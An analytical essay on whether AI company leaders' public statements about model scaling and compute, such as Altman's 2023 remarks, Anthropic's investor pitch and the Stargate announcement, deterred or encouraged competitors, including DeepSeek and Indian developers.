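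Altman's private remarks soon leaked. In May 2023 he met a group of software developers in London, and one of them, Raza Habib, described the meeting in a blog post. According to Fortune (2023), Altman said that a shortage of chips was holding OpenAI back and making its services slower and less reliable. Habib also wrote that articles about the end of giant models had misrepresented Altman. By Habib's account, OpenAI's internal data showed that larger models still performed better. The company expected to make its models perhaps two or three times larger each year, but could no longer increase their size by many orders of magnitude as it had before.

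The private account is barely consistent with the public one. Growth of two or three times a year is slow compared with the years before GPT-4, but it would still make a model 8 to 27 times larger after three years. Someone who heard only the MIT remarks would not have learned that OpenAI still found larger models to be better, which is what a competitor most needed to know. This omission is some evidence of concealment, though the speaker may have had innocent reasons for it, since the remarks were only a few sentences at a conference.

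OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape" as one reason, so the company did consider what rivals could learn from its publications. Yet when asked at MIT whether OpenAI would continue to be transparent, Altman said that it planned to. In *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, Gizmodo found this answer misleading.

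The GPT-5 denial looks more like reassurance to critics. Altman made it in response to a question about the pause letter, repeated it to senators considering regulation, and in India mentioned safety audits as part of the work still to do. But he also volunteered at MIT that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out, so calming people was probably not his only aim.

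Altman's denial was probably true, because knowingly misleading Congress is a crime and many employees would have known about a GPT-5 training run. But it covered only GPT-5, so OpenAI remained free to buy chips, collect data and run experiments under other names. Competitors also could not check the denial against OpenAI's products, because the company had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

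Altman may have been trying to make competitors scale less, since OpenAI might get the chips they did not order during the shortage. But a careful competitor should have given his forecast very little weight, because it fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests for believable talk. If larger models really had stopped being worth their cost, OpenAI would have gained little by warning its rivals, who would otherwise have wasted their money. If larger models were still worthwhile, OpenAI would have gained by persuading rivals that they were not. A company in that position has more reason to make the claim when it is false. The forecast also did not commit OpenAI to anything, because if rivals believed it and trained smaller models, OpenAI would have profited more from training a large one.

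The forecast would also have been an odd way to keep newcomers out, since it implied that start-ups that couldn't afford a giant model didn't need one. If Altman meant to deter anybody, it must have been companies such as Google that could afford to match OpenAI's spending, but those companies had their own researchers to tell them whether making models larger still improved them.

### What the court documents show

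Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, made thousands of pages of internal messages public. A jury then found for the company on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, so the lawyers had little reason to look for messages about the MIT remarks. But some of the documents show how the company's leaders thought about competitors and whom they wanted to reach when they spoke in public.

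On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, which was known for giving its models away, or somebody else did. In the email, quoted in Willison (2026), he expected the release to discourage others from putting out similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, written six months before the MIT event, is direct evidence of an intention to deter investment. The proposed method was quite different from a public statement, though, because a free model takes customers away from a newcomer whether or not the newcomer believes anything OpenAI says.

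*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes similar messages from 2022. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company's open-source plans did not go far enough to "really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another OpenAI leader, wanted to get the technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a release just because Stability was about to publish a similar model. That October, Altman thought OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors.

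In April 2023, the month of the MIT event, Altman suggested that Adam D'Angelo should leave OpenAI's board because of a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, another board member, testified that when the two men spoke, Altman's only stated objection to D'Angelo's product was that it used models from Anthropic, a competitor. Toner suspected that this was an excuse, and that Altman wanted to remove a director who had begun to supervise him more closely.

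When the founders discussed public statements, they mostly talked about recruiting. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the "whole point" of the press release announcing OpenAI was to attract top talent, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later, Sutskever wrote that the company should share all its research for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that it could become less open as it got closer to building AI. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Musk urged the others to achieve something significant within six to nine months, to show "that we are for real".

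These documents make it more plausible that Altman meant his remarks at MIT to deter rivals, because they show that he had been willing to make life harder for them. This remains unproven, since his messages about harming competitors concern products and funding, and the founders' messages about public statements were written seven years before the MIT remarks.

### Suleyman's reply

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In 2022 he started Inflection with Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders took the new company seriously. Sutskever told colleagues he felt betrayed by Hoffman for founding a direct competitor.

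Suleyman was skeptical of the GPT-5 denial. In the 80,000 Hours interview, in late summer 2023, he brought it up himself and added, "Come on." He then said that he did not know, and that it would be better if all developers were honest about their training. Inflection was using 6,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, and would have 22,000 by December. He said people could work out from this what Inflection would be able to train by the following summer, and he urged Google to declare how much compute went into Gemini, its upcoming model.

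His invitation is worth taking up. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a long training run might achieve 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, 22,000 chips would therefore complete

22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Inflection could have used nearly four times as much. But earlier in the interview, Suleyman had said Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. If he meant compute, such a run would have taken these chips about seven years. His monthly figures do not add up either. He said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 chips a month, but without a very large delivery at the end, even four months at 2,000 would have brought it to only 14,000 by December.

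A competitor could thus learn more from the chip counts than from the prediction, and could see from them that the prediction was a boast unless Inflection bought far more hardware. Suleyman presented the disclosure as honesty. It also suited Inflection, which had about 40 employees, had raised more than a billion dollars, and wanted people to see it as a serious contender. The company remained one only until the following spring.

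The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Inflection was speeding up a race that Suleyman considered dangerous. Suleyman replied that the commercial and geopolitical incentives to build these models were overwhelming, and that the models would appear whether or not he took part. When Wiblin suggested that other companies would not change their behaviour if Inflection held back from its training run, Suleyman said, "I think that's absolutely right."

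This belief was convenient for Suleyman, who was in the middle of buying 16,000 chips, but his own conduct is some evidence for it. OpenAI had professed restraint before the Senate, and he doubted it and kept expanding. If other leaders reacted as he did, even a sincere promise to hold back could not have slowed anyone down.

### What OpenAI and Google trained next

Google had announced in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini. The main releases after that were:

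| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Google's first Gemini models |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently much smaller than GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1, which does extra computation before it answers |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |

OpenAI seems to have acted in line with its denial that it was training GPT-5. In March 2024, Altman said he expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025, 28 months after the MIT event.

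The forecast was much less accurate about what developers did with their compute. Newport recounts in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that after GPT-4 they kept increasing both the size of their models and the amount of training. The gains got smaller, and in late 2024 the companies turned to post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from its main body of text. GPT-4.5 was a giant model. OpenAI's total compute, which also serves its customers, roughly tripled in each of the two years after 2023, and by December 2025 the company had committed $1.4 trillion to new data centres, according to Fortune (2025).

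No competitor is known to have shrunk or delayed a training run because of what Altman said. Meyer noted that in the week of the MIT event, Amazon unveiled a family of language models called Titan, and Musk was reportedly buying thousands of chips for a new AI company. Both projects were under way before Altman spoke, as was Google's Gemini, and none of the three companies is known to have changed course afterwards. No public record could rule out that one of them would have spent even more if Altman had said nothing.

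If the denial influenced competitors at all, it may well have encouraged them. The Decoder noted that when Altman testified to the Senate, Google was expected to have Gemini, its most powerful system so far, later that year. A company that is behind has more reason to hurry if it hears that the leader will not release a successor soon.

OpenAI reacted more visibly to a competitor's finished product. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman praised it and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response (Fortune, 2025). By his account, OpenAI was matching a competitor, though in the timing of its releases and not in how much it invested.

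### Whether leaders' views follow their interests

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Many people in the industry who had been sure that larger models would keep improving now said that progress would come from other methods, mainly letting models compute for longer before they answer. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argue that nobody should have trusted industry leaders' forecasts, because their views on scaling follow their commercial interests.

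Narayanan and colleagues give the example of Sutskever, who had been perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling. While he was at OpenAI, the company needed to raise money for large training runs, so he had an incentive to promote scaling. In 2024 he left and founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with far less capital, and had to convince investors that it could still compete. He then told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to an "age of wonder and discovery". Narayanan and colleagues add that private information hardly helps with a three-year forecast, because so many companies are close to the frontier that insiders' knowledge is at most a few months ahead of everyone else's.

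Altman's later statements fit the argument well. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 he predicted OpenAI would need to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. In a later talk at Stanford he said that the data clearly supported continued scaling, and The Decoder reports that he accused a whole generation of researchers of having held AI back by underestimating it. OpenAI could hardly say anything else while raising money for data centres on this scale.

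The vested-interest argument has more trouble explaining Altman's forecast at MIT. In April 2023 OpenAI had the leading model and billions of dollars from Microsoft, so it would presumably have gained if investors had believed that only giant models could compete. Altman said nearly the reverse. Other interests might explain his statement, such as the shortage of chips or the criticism after the pause letter, but a large company has so many interests that one of them will suit almost any statement, which makes this kind of explanation impossible to test. The vested-interest argument is a good reason to discount what executives say about scaling, but it is much less useful for working out what they believe.

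Sutskever may also have changed his mind because the evidence changed. Narayanan and colleagues write that very little new information lay behind the reversal, but they see no reason to doubt that several developers had trained larger models and decided not to release them. People inside those companies had seen disappointing results that outsiders had not, and Sutskever worked at OpenAI until May 2024. He also did not reject scaling altogether, telling Reuters in the same interview that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. Because his interests and his evidence changed at about the same time and in the same direction, his case cannot show which of them changed his mind. An executive who changed position against the company's interest would be a better test.

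Narayanan and colleagues also warned that it was too early to declare scaling dead, and the industry's spending over the following year supports them. A developer that had cancelled its data centres because of the pessimism about scaling in November 2024 would have been short of compute by the end of 2025, when the industry was still buying as much as it could.

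## Telling newcomers not to compete

When Altman visited India in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's business there, asked him where an Indian team should start if it wanted to build something substantial in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Anandan had in mind a small team with about $10 million. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that such a team shouldn't try. He immediately added that it was the team's job to try anyway, and that he believed both things.

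The second half of Altman's answer changes the meaning of the first. He introduced the answer with "the way this works is we're going to tell you", as if leading companies routinely discourage newcomers and expect good founders to ignore them. Someone who really wanted the listener to give up would probably not have framed it this way.

Much of this was left out as the story spread. NDTV reports that C P Gurnani, then chief executive of the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, tweeted that Altman had called it hopeless for Indian companies to compete, and added "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Anandan quoted both halves of the answer and wrote that Indian entrepreneurs intended to try. Altman protested to Gurnani that the question had been about competing with $10 million, and that he had said to try. The Newsweek article *Sam Altman Said India Couldn't Build a ChatGPT Competitor. It Just Did* reports that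 a year later Gurnani remembered him as saying India would never be able to have a large language model. *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’* (Mathew, 2025) reports that the clip drew new criticism in January 2025. An Indian investor who had heard about the remark by then had probably heard a harsher version than Altman's own.

OpenAI had a motive to discourage newcomers. Eight months earlier, Altman had told its board that he hoped to make it harder for new efforts to get funded. But a team with $10 million was no threat to a company whose latest model had reportedly cost $100 million, and the team was worth more to OpenAI as a customer. In his reply to Gurnani, Altman suggested that start-ups look for something nobody had done before. A start-up that took this advice might well have built its product on a model rented from OpenAI. If the remark served the company's interests, it probably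 did so by steering developers towards using models instead of making them.

The answer also seems inconsistent with what Altman had said at MIT in April, that giant models were on their way out. In June he told small teams that they could not compete. A company trying to deter everyone would want rich rivals to believe the first statement and poor ones to believe the second. But Altman was answering different questions, and both answers could be true, because a model can get smaller while the compute needed to train it grows.

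### What Indian developers built

Tech Mahindra accepted the challenge. Gurnani said that the company's chief innovation officer had a plan within six hours. Analytics India Magazine dates the start of the resulting model, Project Indus, to June 2023, and reports that Nikhil Malhotra, who led the project, traced it to a conversation with Gurnani. Companies rarely explain an investment by pointing to a competitor's remark. The dates also fit, because a project this small needed no new data centre. But Malhotra was already working on software that let children write code in their own language, and an IT company gains publicity from such a story.

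Indus was tiny. An early version had 539 million parameters, and a team of 14 trained it on 48 chips for four or five days. A later version, which Intel (2024) tested on its own processors, had 1.2 billion parameters and had learned from 22 billion tokens. By the approximation used earlier, training it took about

6 × (1.2 × 10⁹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations,

or roughly 1/125,000 of the outside estimates for GPT-4. Gurnani put the project's cost at under $5 million. Very little of that can have gone on the early training run, since 48 chips for five days come to 5,760 chip-hours, which would cost about $12,000 at $2 an hour. Collecting text was presumably a larger expense. Malhotra sent teams to Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Bihar to gather Hindi and its dialects, which had little presence in existing training data. Altman's remark had provoked an investment, but in a product that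 hardly competed with OpenAI's.

Sarvam AI, now India's best-known model developer, was founded in response to ChatGPT. Its co-founder Vivek Raghavan told the Financial Times that he and Pratyush Kumar decided to start the company after OpenAI released the product in 2022. The Chinese news site 观察者网 adds in its summary of the interview, *印度AI公司：我们优势很大，有能力赶上中美* (2026), that Indian technology companies had until recently seen no need to join the race for frontier models because they considered applications their strength. Many of them were therefore already staying out before Altman's remarks.

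In March 2024, the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the government invited proposals for Indian foundation models. The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening* (2025) credits DeepSeek with this change of strategy and with an increase in the mission's yearly budget from about $66 million to $240 million. But the budget came out less than two weeks after R1, so officials had probably already settled much of the increase. DeepSeek more plausibly prompted the invitation, because a ministry can issue one quickly. Altman's remark played a smaller part. When the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised DeepSeek for succeeding with limited funds, people took it as an indirect criticism of Altman.

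Altman returned to New Delhi on 5 February 2025 and explained himself on stage beside Vaishnaw. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying he had been speaking "at a very specific time when there was a certain scaling thing". He still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, but said distillation and reasoning models had since made it feasible to do a lot with small ones. Because he had not withdrawn the claim about the frontier, this was more a change in emphasis than the clear shift in perspective that Asoodani (2025) describes in *How OpenAI’s dominance in AI is getting challenged*. He also had a new reason to be tactful, because India had become OpenAI's second-largest market and its users there had tripled in number in a year.

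By July 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals to support, including Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The larger model performs about as well as mid-sized models that other developers release for free. In the company's own comparison, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, it scores 88.3 on a mathematics competition and 45.0 on a test of fixing software, while OpenAI's free GPT-OSS-120B scores 90.0 and 50.6. It does better than the other listed models at finding information on the web. Results in Indian languages are harder to compare because Indian developers have not adopted a common test, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models, still puts the United States and China in the lead.

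Sarvam has since raised $300 million and announced a model with more than a trillion parameters. On 16 November 2026 it opened a service that runs models for other companies on Indian servers. Six of the eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, defends the service as a way to pay for research. Bordoloi also argues that India should not copy the leading developers, because the race costs too much and moves too fast for a newcomer to catch up. Bordoloi is optimistic about Indian AI, but this argument is close to what Altman said in 2023.

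Money still limits what Indian developers can attempt. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis of the government's compute subsidies up to October 2026, which found that foundation-model builders had received 83% of the total, or 10.58 billion rupees. Their combined share is a little over $100 million, about what GPT-4 alone reportedly cost to train. Altman has been right about the frontier so far, but his statement does not seem to have kept Indian developers from building models.

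### Anthropic tells investors that the leaders may become uncatchable

Anthropic made a similar claim in private a few months before Altman's visit to India. In an investor presentation obtained by the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reports that the company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion of it on a model called Claude-Next, meant to be ten times as capable as the strongest of the day.

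Anthropic is less likely to have intended to deter competitors because it was addressing investors. It did not publish the presentation, and a company asking for billions has an obvious reason to tell investors that the opportunity is about to close. But investors also decide whether newcomers get funding. An investor who believed the pitch had a reason to fund Anthropic in 2023 and to reject a new start-up in 2027. A pitch can therefore keep out competitors who never hear it, although nothing in the reported passages shows that Anthropic hoped for this.

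A rival that did read the leaked passage might have decided to spend more, because winning is worth far more if nobody can overturn the lead. Altman had told small teams that it was already too late for them to compete. Anthropic's version implied that there was still time, but not much, and a company with enough money would take that as a reason to hurry.

Commentators have disagreed about whether "anyone" included OpenAI or meant only new entrants. On the second reading, two or three leaders keep pace with each other and nobody else finds it worthwhile to join. The leaders could hold improved models in reserve, and release them or cut prices if a newcomer became a threat. This would deter newcomers only if they believed the reserve existed. The reserve resembles Dixit's finished plant, because the leaders have already paid for the models and would lose little by using them.

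The figures in the presentation were less frightening than the prediction. Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take about 10²⁵ operations, half of what outsiders now think GPT-4 used. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by then, so it would have known that a run of this size was nothing to fear.

Investors kept funding newcomers. In June 2023, the month of Altman's remark, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million weeks after its founding, and Inflection raised $1.3 billion. Musk announced xAI in July. The founders and investors must have begun most of their talks before Altman spoke, so the deals are weak evidence about his influence. They do show that many investors were unconvinced by the general argument that newcomers had come too late.

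### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

A Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in July 2023, about a month after Altman's remark. Eighteen months later the new company had a model that competed with OpenAI's. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it followed with R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek gave the cost of training V3 in a technical report, assuming that it had rented its chips at $2 an hour. They were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

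| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Refinement afterwards | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The amount of computation is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the main stage of training would have taken 54 days.

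But the total covers only the final run. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in the same report that they had left out earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries, the cost of obtaining data, and R1's additional training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Buying 2,048 such chips at roughly $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had invested some $1.6 billion in servers. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian consultant quoted in the BBC's *India seeks AI breakthrough*, also objected that "there was much more capital behind it" when others took DeepSeek's total as proof that India could do the same cheaply.

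In an essay that January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairer comparison than the many commentators who had set the cost of DeepSeek's final training run against American companies' entire budgets. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is perhaps five or ten times the cost of DeepSeek's run. He also argued that V3 was about as cheap as one would expect from the usual yearly fall in costs. Amodei was hardly neutral, since DeepSeek competed with Anthropic and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but he was right to distinguish the cost of a run from a company's budget.

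Altman's claim is right in the narrow form he gave it, because a team with $10 million in total could have paid for V3's final run but not for the researchers and failed experiments behind it. The broader version that circulated in India, that nobody outside a few American companies should try to compete, does not hold up. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, reports signs that DeepSeek used the output of OpenAI's o1 to start R1's training in reasoning. Following is cheaper than leading if the follower can learn from the leader's product, so "hopeless" described overtaking OpenAI much better than it described reaching OpenAI's level of a year earlier.

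On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value as shareholders wondered whether developers would still need so many chips. The developers said they would. Altman said that compute mattered more than ever. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. In New Delhi the following week, Altman likewise said that people would use AI for many more things as it became cheaper.

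The companies' actions were consistent with this. OpenAI continued with Stargate, a data-centre venture it had announced the day after R1 came out, and the large cloud companies confirmed or raised their spending plans within about two weeks. OpenAI also released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January and let people use it for free. But it had promised in December to release that model around the end of January, so DeepSeek cannot have hastened it much.

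OpenAI did change course on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Altman admitted at the end of January that OpenAI's lead had shrunk and that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Two months later he announced it would release one. Goldman's sources in the industry doubted that DeepSeek was the main cause. They cited business customers who wanted models they could run on their own machines, and competition from Meta, which already gave its models away.

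In contrast to Altman's remark, DeepSeek's cost figure suggested that a newcomer could afford to compete. There is little sign that the company published it to influence anyone's investment. The figure had appeared in a technical report, with its limits stated, a month before most people noticed it. Yet it encouraged Indian officials more than anything Altman said had discouraged them, probably because DeepSeek also released a working model that they could download and try.

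### Companies that stopped training frontier models

Several developers did give up, most of them within six months of one another. Inflection was the first. In March 2024, less than a year after Suleyman had promised models 100 times larger than those at the frontier, Microsoft hired him and most of his staff and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection then turned to adapting AI for businesses. In November, its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that the company was no longer trying to compete on next-generation models.

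Adept, a San Francisco start-up that was building AI to operate other software, stopped training its own general models in June 2024, when Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team. Adept said that continuing would have required it to devote a great deal of attention to raising money. Character.AI, known for its chatbots with invented personalities, made a similar deal with Google in August. It said that many more pre-trained models had become available since its founding, and that it saw an advantage in using them alongside its own. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that frontier training had become insanely expensive and very hard to finance even for a large start-up. In September Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German developer Aleph Alpha, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business or justify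 the investment.

None of these companies blamed a competitor's announcement. They cited the cost of training, the difficulty of raising money and the ready supply of other developers' models. These explanations are also convenient, because it is easier to say that the market changed than that the product didn't attract customers. In three of the four cases, a much larger company was also offering the founders jobs and the shareholders money, and a founder who accepts such an offer has not necessarily lost the will to compete.

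The deterrent effect of high costs is hard to separate from that of developers' statements about them. A start-up deciding now whether it can afford to train a model next year needs to forecast what the leading developers will spend, and it bases much of that forecast on what they say. In April 2024, Amodei said in a podcast interview with Ezra Klein that models then in training cost about $1 billion, and that the figure might reach $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Adept had raised about $415 million in total. If its managers believed Amodei, they had reason to stop before spending the money they had left.

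In that case the statements would have affected when companies left more than whether they left. If every executive had kept quiet, Adept would still have found out what a competitive model cost when it tried to train one, and would have run short of money a year or so later. A forecast can change the outcome only if it is exaggerated and people believe it, because then it drives out companies that could have afforded the actual cost. V3 suggests that forecasts based on the leaders' spending were too high for a company content to follow closely behind. All four companies had left by the time DeepSeek published its figure.

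### Why deterred companies are hard to see

These four companies had announced that they were building models, so the press noticed when they stopped. A team that hears "it's hopeless" and never starts leaves no public record. Its members keep their jobs or found a company that does something else, and have no reason to tell anyone.

Suppose that 100 teams are thinking about training a foundation model when a leading executive calls the attempt hopeless. Sixty give up, 30 carry on as before and 10 try harder because the remark annoyed them. A year later, a journalist finds the 40 remaining teams. Ten say that the remark spurred them on, and none says that it put them off. The remark removed most of the competition, but to the journalist it appears to have created some. If the 60 teams would have dropped out anyway once they saw the price of chips, the remark deterred nobody, and the journalist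 would still find the same 40 teams. Gurnani's tweet and Project Indus are what one would expect in either case.

Such words are most likely to deter investors. A founder may be stubborn and has often spent years preparing, whereas an investor has not yet committed any money and can easily put it elsewhere. Venture capital firms keep records of the companies that approached them and why they declined. If an outsider could read those records from before and after June 2023, they would be better evidence than all the public replies to Altman.

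India's call for proposals is a partial substitute, because it recorded teams that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It drew 67 proposals at first, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, and the government's Press Information Bureau put the number at over 500 by December 2025. The government was offering chips for about $1.20 an hour, when the market rate was $2 to $3. If Altman had persuaded Indian engineers that the attempt was pointless, a discount probably would not have led so many of them to apply. Some may have been discouraged until DeepSeek changed their minds, and a few will have applied mainly for the subsidy. But Indian AI start-ups raised only $780 million in 2024, against $97 billion in the United States, so most teams that stayed out in 2023 probably could not have paid for a large training run whatever Altman had said.

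## The Stargate announcement and OpenAI's compute commitments

On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman joined President Donald Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. No AI developer had announced anything so large, so if public statements about capacity could persuade competitors to hold back, this one had a better chance than most of doing so.

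### What the partners had on the day

OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX were to provide the initial equity. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the partners were still finalising "definitive agreements" and looking for sites. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to put in about $19 billion. Even if both did so, most of the first $100 billion would have to come from other investors and lenders, and the partners only expected the remaining $400 billion to follow.

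Elon Musk attacked the plan within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that he had it on good authority that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Musk had reasons to talk the project down, since he owned a competing developer and was suing OpenAI. But Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), analysts at SemiAnalysis, thought both men were partly right, since SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the cluster, but builders were already working on it in Texas.

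The Texas site is weak evidence for the rest of the plan because it predated Stargate. Data Center Dynamics said it was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. A competitor could see from satellite images that the site was real, but could not learn anything from them about the other several hundred billion dollars of planned spending.

OpenAI had wanted something similar for at least a year. It had hoped that Microsoft, then its main backer and only cloud provider, would build a $100 billion, five-gigawatt data centre. BeBeez reports that the talks failed in 2024, with Microsoft wary of spending so much on a growing rival and OpenAI frustrated by Microsoft's pace. Trump's election gave OpenAI another chance, but it now needed new lenders, landlords and power suppliers. Its January 2025 announcement opened with American leadership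 and jobs, and ended with an appeal to companies that could provide land, power, construction or equipment. It reads as a message to the government and suppliers. OpenAI may also have hoped to unsettle competitors, but it had plenty of reason to make the announcement without that.

### Responses in the following three weeks

Two companies and two governments announced or restated large spending plans soon afterwards:

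| Date in 2025 | Plan | Did the speaker name Stargate? | Was the budget already set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Microsoft: $80 billion in its current financial year | Only when an interviewer asked about it | Yes |
| 24 January | Meta: $60–65 billion during 2025 | No | Probably most of it |
| 9 February | France: €109 billion of private investment | Yes | In part |
| 11 February | European Union: €200 billion of public and private investment | No | In part |

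Microsoft had published its $80 billion figure on 3 January, halfway through the financial year it covered, so its plan was not a response to Stargate. When an interviewer asked Satya Nadella about Musk's claim, he said he was "good for" his $80 billion, a remark Fortune (2025) used in its headline. He was contrasting Microsoft's money with funding that Stargate might not have.

On the day Stargate was announced, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let it claim new business from OpenAI before other cloud companies could (Fortune, 2025). In February and March, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped several data-centre leases and deals, largely because it had decided not to support further training by OpenAI. This is the closest recorded example of a company investing less because of Stargate, but Microsoft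 cut back as OpenAI's supplier, because others were going to build the capacity, rather than as a discouraged competitor.

Mark Zuckerberg posted about Meta's budget three days after the White House event. He did not mention Stargate, though he did write of extending American technology leadership. Meta must have been planning the budget before the event, since it had told investors the previous October to expect capital expenditure to grow significantly in 2025 and had announced a huge data centre in Louisiana in December. It would normally have given the figure with its results on 29 January, but perhaps Stargate, or the excitement over DeepSeek, led Zuckerberg to disclose it five days early. If so, a rival's announcement affected the timing of Meta's disclosure, but there is no sign that it changed what Meta built.

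President Emmanuel Macron was much more direct, calling the French plan France's equivalent of Stargate. The comparison roughly holds per person. At the exchange rate of the time, €109 billion was about $112 billion, or some $1,650 for each person in France, while Stargate's $500 billion came to about $1,500 for each American. But the French money consisted of pledges by private investors, and Macron's officials could choose which ones to count. He had also planned for months to host the Paris AI summit at which he would present them. The largest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, whose investment company MGX was also funding Stargate. Macron's statement is good evidence that Stargate shaped how France presented its plan, but it is much less clear whether Stargate brought in any extra money.

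Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion programme called InvestAI at the same summit. She compared its planned computing centres to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of the total, and the Commission said that its first contributions would come from existing programmes. Like the French plan, InvestAI followed DeepSeek's release as closely as it followed Stargate, so nobody can attribute it to either with much confidence.

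### OpenAI's commitments grow, shrink and grow again

Stargate made little visible progress beyond Abilene in its first six months. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the new company had not completed a single data-centre deal. The next day Oracle and OpenAI announced an agreement for another 4.5 gigawatts. Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape* counted this towards a total commitment of 10 gigawatts. Siegler, a technology commentator, observed that OpenAI was now using the Stargate name for deals outside the original joint venture, and that Stargate still seemed to exist only in name.

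In September the partners brought journalists to Abilene and announced five more sites. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) put the project's plans at 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Fortune (2025) described the event as an attempt to answer critics. Altman told the visitors that even this capacity would not meet demand for ChatGPT. The remark was meant for investors who doubted that OpenAI could sell so much computing, and it probably also raised competitors' estimates of the market.

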